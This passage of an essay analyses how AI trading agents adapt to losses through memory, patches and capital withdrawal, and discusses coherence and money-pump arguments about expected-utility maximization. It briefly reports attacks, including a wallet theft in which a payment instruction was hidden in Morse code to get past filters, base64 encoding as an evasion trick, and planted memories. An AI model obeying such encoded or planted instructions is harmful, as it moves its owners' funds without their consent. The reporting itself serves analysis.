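A note normally affects one agent, and a withdrawal affects one account. But if many people share an agent, one planted memory can harm them all. A rule like Numerai's also applies to every participant, although only those who score badly lose money.

A patch can be precise if developers know what went wrong. In the May 2026 theft from Grok's wallet, the attacker hid the payment instruction in Morse code, according to the OECD. A filter for Morse code would have missed the same message in base64, an encoding that BeInCrypto lists among common tricks. Ignoring everything Grok posts would have stopped both, but it would also have blocked legitimate requests.

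Memory is much less precise when the agent learns from market returns. On InvestorBench, Wu and colleagues found that retrieved lessons had a detectable effect on about 85% of days, but whether a lesson had helped before did not predict whether it would help again. Withdrawing capital is even less precise, because it stops an agent's good trades along with its bad ones.

None of these changes is permanent. An agent's memory can disappear too soon or last too long. Lobstar Wilde lost track of its tokens after a restart, while a DXAP agent kept following a strategy its owner had deleted. Patches last until someone removes them, as Bankr's developers did by accident. A withdrawal lasts until the capital's owner or someone else funds the agent again.

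### A common measure

Economists have a similar problem when they try to explain why an industry has become more productive. Its factories may have improved, or better factories may have grown while worse ones shrank or closed. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan separate these effects with a formula that also works for losses.

Take a particular fault, such as buying back a token immediately after selling it. Let $p_i$ be the number of losses it causes per 100 trades by agent $i$, and let $s_i$ be that agent's share of all the capital. The capital-weighted loss rate is $P=\sum_i s_ip_i$. With 0 for the start of a period and 1 for the end, the change in the rate is

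$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta P={}&\sum_{C}s_{i0}\Delta p_i+\sum_C(p_{i0}-P_0)\Delta s_i+\sum_C\Delta p_i\Delta s_i\\
&+\sum_N s_{i1}(p_{i1}-P_0)-\sum_X s_{i0}(p_{i0}-P_0)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $C$ stands for agents present throughout, $N$ for new agents and $X$ for those that left. The first term is the change within agents, and the second is the movement of capital between them. The third, the cross term, captures whether capital moved towards agents whose loss rates were rising or falling. The last two measure entry and exit.

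Here is an invented example with three agents and no entry or exit:

| Agent | Share of capital | Losses per 100 trades | Within | Between | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 → 0.4 | 10 → 7 | −1.50 | −0.28 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.3 → 0.3 | 6 → 5 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 → 0.3 | 2 → 2 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |
| All agents | 1.0 → 1.0 | 7.2 → 4.9 | −1.80 | −0.80 | +0.30 |

The loss rate falls by 2.3 points. If capital had stayed where it was, changes within the agents would have reduced it by 1.8 points. If the agents had stayed the same, moving the capital would have reduced it by 0.8 points. These two effects add up to 2.6 points, and the positive cross term offsets 0.3 points of that because a tenth of the capital left agent A and did not benefit from A's improvement.

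Suppose version records and a comparison with similar unpatched agents attribute 2 points of A's improvement, and all of B's, to patches. Patches then account for

$$0.5\times(-2)+0.3\times(-1)=-1.3$$

and the remaining −0.5 might be due to memory. It might also be due to luck, a calmer market or new instructions from the owner. Luck is a particular problem if researchers choose agents because they have just had a bad month, since many would do better the next month anyway.

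The formula is closely related to the Price equation, which biologists use to separate natural selection from changes within organisms or their descendants. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, shows that the Price equation combines the within and cross terms. In the example, this gives −1.5 for changes within agents and leaves selection at −0.8.

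Foster and colleagues also use a method that averages the starting and final shares, which makes it less sensitive to measurement errors. It gives −1.65 within agents and −0.65 between them. Changes within agents contribute more under all three methods, but the choice of method can matter much more in real data. For US manufacturing from 1977 to 1987, Foster and colleagues attribute 48% of productivity growth to improvements within factories under the first method and 65% under the averaged one.

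Holm also extends the Price equation to groups, which would help when agents share software. If A and B use one framework and C uses another, −0.65 of the −0.8 comes from capital moving between frameworks, and only −0.15 from capital moving between A and B. A researcher could then tell whether investors were leaving one bad agent or the framework it uses.

### What the formula leaves out

An agent's share of capital can fall even if nobody withdraws anything. Suppose the three agents start with $1 million in total, A loses $60,000, B loses $20,000 and C breaks even. Those trading results would account for about −0.16 of the movement between agents, and owners' transfers would have to account for the other −0.64.

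The formula also uses shares, so its result doesn't change if every owner withdraws half their money, even though only half as much is at risk. A study should therefore report the total amount of capital as well as the loss rate.

For each agent, it would need:

- daily balances, deposits and withdrawals, including for agents that later closed
- every trade and open position, with a consistent way of identifying losses caused by the fault
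- the model and harness versions, with installation dates
- the owner's instructions and the memory the model saw at each decision.

Even with these records, isolating the effect of memory would require a controlled test, and luck would be a large obstacle. Barton and colleagues found that results from identical prompts differed by about $3,500.

DXRG already has many of these records for DXAP, including each agent's prompt and settings on every turn, but most of those accounts were simulated. DX Terminal Pro used real money, but its software was frozen and its agents had only a short memory. Neither deployment is suitable for comparing all three channels at once.

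### Which way works for which problem

The evidence favours patches for faults that developers can locate. The strongest example is the prompt tests that Barton and colleagues ran before DX Terminal Pro. The Bankr thefts also support this, since both happened while the rule about Grok was missing. Zhang's agent shows that a model can sometimes find such a fault itself, but the agent still needed software to turn the discovery into a working rule.

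When losses come from poor trading judgement, the evidence doesn't show that any of the three makes agents better. Memory produced no reliable gain in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The stop and target on DXAP would have reduced losses, but the fleet would probably still have lost money. Past results on DXAP gave owners almost no help in choosing a better agent. When no agent has an edge, the most dependable way to lose less is to put less money into all of them, through withdrawals or limits on position size.

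The case that capital does the most is strongest for agents that nobody maintains. If the operator never installs updates, a patch to the framework can't help, and the agent's notes may go stale. The agent stops doing damage when its money runs out or someone withdraws it, which can take a long time when fees are low. If an abandoned agent trades its whole balance in and out once a day and breaks even before fees, it loses half its money in about 15 days at DX Terminal Pro's fees but in about 630 days at DXAP's. A service that runs its customers' agents can avoid this by updating them itself.

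### Does capital win in the long run?

These abandoned agents suggest that capital might matter more over several years than in a short study. Suppose 1,000 agents have equal capital and the same fault, which causes 10 losses per 100 trades. A patch reduces this to 2, and 700 operators install it, so the average falls from 10 to 4.4. Over the next year, the other 300 agents run out of money or their operators close them, and the average among the remaining agents falls to 2.

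The patch directly accounts for 5.6 points of the improvement, and the disappearance of unpatched agents for 2.4. If only 300 operators had installed the patch, the two figures would be swapped. In this example, the withdrawal of capital accounts for more of the improvement than the patch whenever less than half the money is in agents that receive the patch. Nobody knows that share for ElizaOS. It could be high if people with large accounts update more carefully, even if most small operators never update.

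But moving capital can have this effect only because the patch made some agents safer than others. When all 1,000 agents had the same fault, moving money between them would have left the average at 10. New agents can also lower the average if their operators install the repaired version from the start. Under the formula, that would count as entry, although the improvement came from the patch.

The time between measurements also affects the answer. If researchers compare only the beginning and end of the year in this example, the exit term is zero because the agents that closed were no worse than average at the beginning. The 2.4 points appear in the cross term. If researchers also measure just after the patch, the same points count as exit and movement of capital between agents. Holm expects that adding up shorter periods will make selection among surviving firms look stronger and the effects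 of entry and exit look weaker.

Evidence from factories partly supports this long-run argument. In studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, US factories that closed accounted for 2% of employment over one year and 28% over ten years. But openings and closures contributed only about a quarter of productivity growth from 1977 to 1987. Improvements within surviving factories contributed about half or more, so capital isn't necessarily the main cause even over a long period. Trading agents may differ because an agent takes much less time to replace than a factory.

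Capital could also have an indirect effect if developers repair software because they fear losing customers. The formula would count those repairs as changes within agents, even if the threat of withdrawal caused them. This is plausible for a company like Bankr that wants people to keep using its wallets. DXRG also had a reason to fix faults before inviting people to deposit real money.

It's a weaker explanation for all the repairs to ElizaOS. Its maintainers don't hold most operators' money, and at least one outsider reported faults without being paid. But the project had a different kind of financial interest. Its related token, ai16z, reached a market value of $2.7 billion in January 2025, according to Yu and colleagues, so some contributors may have wanted to protect the project's reputation.

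Researchers could test this explanation by comparing faults of similar severity across services and checking whether developers fix them sooner when customers can withdraw more money at short notice. Looking only for withdrawals before each repair could miss cases where the developer prevented them by acting early.

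## Whether each way of adapting makes agents coherent

An agent can stop losing money without becoming more coherent. A patch can block a bad trade that the model still prefers, or the owner can withdraw all the capital, leaving the agent no money to lose. The argument from competition requires losses to change agents until those still trading choose as expected-utility maximizers do. Researchers have argued for years about whether this would happen, mostly using hypothetical agents. With trading agents, they can follow the effects of each repair trade by trade.

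### A force that may not finish its work

Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources without gaining anything it values. Because this definition uses the system's own values, nobody can defend the loss as something the system prefers.

Yudkowsky's version works without an adversary. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the administrator spends $100,000 to save one life in one ward and turns down a chance to save a life for $50,000 in another. Moving the money would save more lives. A budget that can't be improved in this way implies a consistent price on a life, even if the administrator never thought of one.

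Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues more modestly that there are pressures towards coherence. An incoherent agent may have a reason to reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may have a reason to make it more coherent, and coherent rivals may beat it. These pressures correspond roughly to memory, patches and capital withdrawal, but they don't always make agents coherent. Grace points out that after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of decisions between gambles in which many people break the independence axiom. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee that advanced AI will reach it.

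### Every pattern of trades fits some utility function

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that calling an agent an expected-utility maximizer tells us nothing about what it will do. Take any agent, let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

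The agent always does what gives it the most utility under this function. That holds for a robot that only twitches and for the agent from the first section that swaps three tokens in a circle, because its utility function could reward each swap.

Paying to return to the same state can be rational. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but they wanted the trip. *A confusion about preference orderings* makes the same point about an agent that pays each time it goes round a cycle. The agent can be rational if its preferences concern how long it spends in each state, and not just which state it is in.

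DX Terminal Pro may have given owners a reason to have their agents trade in circles. According to the article that MEXC reposted, 80% of the tokens distributed after the event depended on trading volume. A circle of three swaps, each with a 2.3% fee, cost 6.7% of the money involved. If an owner expected the rewards for that volume to be worth more than the fees, trading in a circle would have made sense.

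Grace replies that coherence depends on what the agent wants, not only on what an observer could imagine it wanting. In one example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't use the morning classes. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence, but if its internal preferences are for a good membership and for saving money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

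This reply applies much more easily to a trading agent than to a twitching robot, since most owners want more money. But an agent can want money and also care about other things. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) uses finance to argue that an agent with preferences about its own actions can in theory compete as well as one that cares only about profit. For instance, an agent might refuse to trade on stolen information and still earn nearly as much as its rivals. Competition would then put little pressure on it to give up that preference.

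### The missing theorem

Thornley disputes a different premise, that theorems prove agents must maximize expected utility or risk a needless loss. According to Thornley, none of the theorems people cite does so. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that agents who satisfy its four axioms behave as expected-utility maximizers, but it isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns needless losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

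The weak point is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between $100 of ether and a digital artwork, and adding $1 to the ether doesn't change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because an agent indifferent between the artwork and $100 of ether would prefer $101 of ether to the artwork. Somebody could get an agent with this gap to swap $101 of ether for the artwork and then the artwork for $100 of ether, leaving it $1 poorer.

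The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up $101, it refuses $100 and keeps the artwork. It never has to act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer the $100 to the artwork. Thornley concludes that agents with incomplete preferences can protect themselves without becoming expected-utility maximizers. This also weakens the case for the other axioms, since the arguments for them in *Money-Pump Arguments* depend on completeness.

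One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that its title is wrong, and that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and against other routes to the same conclusion. The policy is also difficult to follow in practice, because the agent needs a record of every option it has turned down. The agents in DX Terminal Pro saw only a short list of their recent actions, so they could not have followed the policy for long.

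Bales finds another gap in the argument for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a terrible outcome, however small. Paying may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a slightly lower risk in return.

Bales also doubts that capable agents would try to satisfy all the axioms, because doing so takes computing power and development work that might be better used to understand the market. An agent with circular preferences may even have a reason to keep them. The cyclic agent prefers token A to token C. A successor with the opposite preference would pay to swap A for C, which is paying for something worse by the original agent's preferences. Bales accepts the weaker claim that AI will come closer to coherence in situations it meets often, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

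### A memory that stops the loop

The cyclic agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and pays 1% for each swap. Suppose it keeps a perfect record of its trades and follows a rule never to take back a token it has given up. Starting with 100 units of A, it swaps to B and then to C. It then refuses an offer of A, which stops the loop and leaves it with 98.01 units of C.

However, no ranking of A, B and C explains its choices. If an agent with the same preferences and rule starts with C, it will accept A because it has never owned A. Two agents can therefore hold the same token and receive the same offer but respond differently because of their histories.

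| Starts with | Swaps to | Then refuses | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, then C | A | C |
| B | C, then A | B | A |
| C | A, then B | C | B |

In every row, the agent pays two fees and ends up with a token it prefers less than the one it started with. The rule limits the damage but doesn't give the agent a good result by its own standards.

Thornley's policy doesn't solve this problem either. Once the agent has turned down all three tokens, it has turned down something it prefers to each of them. The policy then forbids every choice, including keeping what the agent has. This isn't a counterexample to Thornley's proof, which applies only to agents whose strict preferences are transitive.

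Money-pump arguments usually rule out this kind of repair by assuming that how rational a choice is depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent did earlier. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this principle. Software that keeps a trading history need not follow it. The best reply is that memory has changed the agent's choices but not its preferences. When it refuses A, it still prefers A to the C it holds. Gustafsson argues against such "resolute choice", in which an agent sticks to a plan even when its preferences at the time favour something else.

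The rule also fails against fairly simple variations. Anyone can create a fourth token on a blockchain, and the agent will swap again if it prefers that token to C. With the 12 tokens in DX Terminal Pro, the rule would allow up to 11 swaps, which at 2.3% each would cost about 23% of the agent's money. If a restart erased the record, the agent could repeat the whole sequence.

An agent that looks ahead can lose money in another way. In Gustafsson's second money pump, the agent pays a small fee to keep A because it foresees that refusing would leave it with C. It never gives up A, so the rule against taking tokens back never applies. A short-sighted agent would refuse to pay, because refusing lets it keep A for the moment. Replacing the model with one that plans further ahead could therefore expose the agent to a loss that its old notes don't cover.

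### Patches that slow the loop or stop it

A developer can build a similar rule into the harness, but its effect depends on the details. The table shows what happens to 100 units if the agent would otherwise swap every five minutes at a fee of 1%.

| Rule | Swaps | Left after one day | Left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 288 a day | 5.5 | Almost nothing |
| Wait 40 minutes before rebuying a token | 72 a day | 48.5 | Almost nothing |
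| No more than three swaps a day | 3 a day | 97.0 | 40.5 |
| Wait a day before rebuying a token | 2 a day | 98.0 | 54.7 |
| Never rebuy a token | 2 in total | 98.0 | 98.0 |

Under the limit of three swaps a day, the agent still loses about 3% of its money every day. DX Terminal Pro's prompt recommended the 40-minute wait, though it also discouraged round trips in general. Waiting a day works better, but the agent resumes the loop as soon as the ban on each token ends. Only the permanent ban stops the loop, and it would be a bad rule for most traders, who sometimes have good reasons to buy back a token they sold.

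None of these rules changes the model's preferences, so even under the permanent ban it would keep trying to buy A. The loop would start again if someone moved the model to a harness without the rule, or dropped the rule in a rewrite, as Bankr's developers did with theirs.

Limiting the actions available to an agent can block an attack that no developer has thought of, which a rule about particular tokens can't do. For example, a ban on rebuying token A wouldn't stop an agent from paying a fee to keep A, because that isn't a purchase. But the agents in DX Terminal Pro couldn't pay such a fee, because they could only submit swaps.

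### What survives when the money leaves

If the owner withdraws half the cyclic agent's money, the agent repeats the same cycle of trades with half as much. Any gain in coherence has to occur across the population, as money moves from incoherent agents to coherent ones. That requires agents to differ in coherence, the more coherent ones to keep more money, and later agents to resemble those that kept more.

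Rules that remove agents for losing money can easily favour incoherent agents over coherent ones. Taoshi's subnet removed any agent whose account fell more than 10% below its peak. Under that rule, a cyclic agent that makes one swap a month at a fee of 1% would last 11 months if prices stayed the same. A coherent agent with no edge and returns that vary by 3% a day would last about 11 days on average. The rule would usually remove the coherent agent first because it takes larger risks.

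An agent may survive without being coherent. It may hardly trade, so its preferences cost it nothing. Its developers may have protected it with a limit on orders. It may also have been lucky. If all three tokens rose by 4% a day, the cyclic agent with a limit of three swaps a day would gain about 0.9% a day after fees. An investor who looked only at its returns might give it more money.

Bales observes that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. An agent's circular preferences can therefore persist through any amount of competition if nobody offers it the trades that would reveal them.

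### What later agents inherit

After a loss, a trading memory determines which lessons a single agent keeps. The next agent gets those lessons only if somebody copies the memory file, which may also contain outdated instructions. A patch changes both the agent and its software, and every later agent that runs the new version gets the new rule. These agents' preferences are no better, though, because the model is the same.

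After owners withdraw capital, what later agents inherit depends on what the owners do next. An owner might copy the settings of an agent that made money, which also copies its faults, or start again with a newer model. Where all the agents share one model, as in DX Terminal Pro, moving money between them can't favour a more coherent model.

Further training can change a model's preferences themselves. If developers trained a model on trades and graded it on the money left at the end, the training would penalize circular trading, and every agent that used the new model would have the changed preferences. In the two examples of further training so far, DXRG trained a model on turns from its own harness to improve the model's trading decisions, and Patlan and colleagues trained one to resist false memories. Neither group reports whether the training made preferences more coherent.

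### Can the developer and the agent be coherent together?

Perhaps the model's preferences don't need to be coherent, as long as the developer corrects the results. Grace describes a person who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they could have done better, which gives the person a reason to reform the AI even if the purchase fits the AI's own preferences.

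This is a good description of a developer who watches an agent closely and can change it quickly. Together, the cyclic agent and a permanent ban form a system that no longer goes in circles. An evaluation of an "agent" normally covers the harness as well as the model, so it would be reasonable to judge the two together here.

But there are often more than two parties, and they want different things. The owner of an ElizaOS agent wants profits, the maintainers want software that suits thousands of users, and the operator may not install the maintainers' repairs. Bales shows that a group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a board of the three that decides by majority vote will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies still use majority votes in competitive markets,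 presumably because circular preferences rarely cost them much or because voting has other benefits.

The reply also changes the conclusion of the argument from competition. If coherence belongs to the developer and the agent together, the agent needn't have coherent goals of its own. The combined system may serve the developer's goals, and the protection can disappear if the developer stops maintaining it. The argument would then support predictions about well-run companies more than about the AI systems they use.

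### Do narrow repairs add up?

A developer who keeps fixing faults might eventually produce an agent with no exploitable preferences. This depends on whether the repairs change the agent's preferences or block trades.

Changing one preference at a time can create new circles. Suppose the cyclic agent also prefers A to a fourth token, D, and D to C. To break the original circle, a developer retrains the agent to prefer C to A. It now ranks A, B and C consistently, with C above B and B above A. But it also prefers C to A, A to D, and D to C, which is a new circle. With 12 tokens, each pair belongs to 10 groups of three, so a developer would have to check all 10 after every change.

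Blocking trades is safer, because removing a possible swap can't create a new loop. Suppose the developer blocks only swaps from C to A. The agent will still swap A for B and B for C, but the sequence ends there. If the developer blocks one swap in every possible loop, nobody can lead the agent back to where it started.

The resulting agent still isn't coherent. It moves from A to B and from B to C, so transitivity requires it to accept a direct swap from A to C. It refuses, because the model still prefers A to C. Thornley accuses Omohundro of confusing transitivity with the absence of loops. Developers who add a block whenever they find a loop would achieve only the absence of loops, which is the weaker property. Their agent would also trade less and less, since every block removes an option.

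Instead of adding rules about particular tokens, a developer could do better by having the model estimate each token's expected return and risk. Ordinary code would then combine those estimates into a single score for each token and choose the one with the highest score after fees. As long as the estimates stayed the same, the agent could not choose token A over B, B over C and C over A, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's. This repair would also cover new tokens. However, the coherence would come from the code, and the agent could still lose money if the estimates were wrong or an attacker manipulated them.

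### Could better models do this for themselves?

More capable models might notice that they are trading in circles and stop without help from developers. Shah points out that people shouldn't expect to find faults in the choices of an agent much smarter than they are, since the agent could find them itself. It might leave some alone because fixing them isn't worth the effort.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that stronger models are at least more consistent. When Barton and colleagues repeated the same market situations, Claude Fable 5 changed its trades much less often than two Qwen models did. But the test only measures whether a model repeats its choices, so an agent with circular preferences could get a perfect score by choosing B over A, C over B and A over C every time.

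Barton and colleagues report no test for circular preferences, such as preferring token A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a test would give a model the same market data repeatedly and ask it to choose between two tokens each time. Twelve tokens form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of the groups on average, or 55, while a model with a consistent ranking would have none. Researchers would need to repeat each question and vary the order of the tokens, because random variation or a preference for the first option could otherwise look like a circular preference.

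Zhang's agent found the position limit that never applied during its nightly review, which shows that a model can find a mismatch between a rule's purpose and its effect. Such a model could probably also detect from its own records that it had bought the same three tokens ten times in a day. It might then add a rule against doing so, which would again change its trades but not its preferences.

### How many of the losses involved incoherent preferences?

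None of the recorded losses clearly came from incoherence. The agents in DX Terminal Pro, DXAP and Alpha Arena lost money mainly through price moves and fees. The thefts from aixbt and Grok's wallet involved unauthorized access or false instructions, and Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens because it was wrong about how many it had. A perfectly coherent agent could have suffered all of these losses. Some of the frequent trading in DX Terminal Pro may have been circular, but the published figures don't separate circular trades from trades that followed new information.

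In tests before DX Terminal Pro, agents mentioned fees far more often when the sentence about them came first in the prompt. This is the clearest sign of incoherence, because a coherent agent should have given the same fee the same weight wherever it appeared. The fault made agents trade too little. The team repaired it before launch by rearranging the prompt, but the model presumably remained just as sensitive to the order of its instructions.

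The agents' use of leverage on DXAP is harder to judge. Median leverage was 5× in both the calmest and the most volatile group of positions, although typical hourly price moves were about 5.6 times as large in the volatile group. A standard model of a risk-averse investor gives the best leverage as

$$L^*=\frac{\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the volatility and $\gamma$ measures the investor's dislike of risk. For the same leverage to be right in both groups, the expected return would have to be more than 30 times as high in the volatile one. In fact, the median return there was much worse.

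The agents accepted far more risk in one group than in the other with no better results, so they look like the hospital administrator who pays different prices for the same thing. They may have been incoherent, but they may also have been coherent and far too optimistic about volatile tokens, or following the leverage that their owners named. The fixed stop and target would have reduced the losses under any of these explanations, even if the agents had kept choosing 5× leverage.
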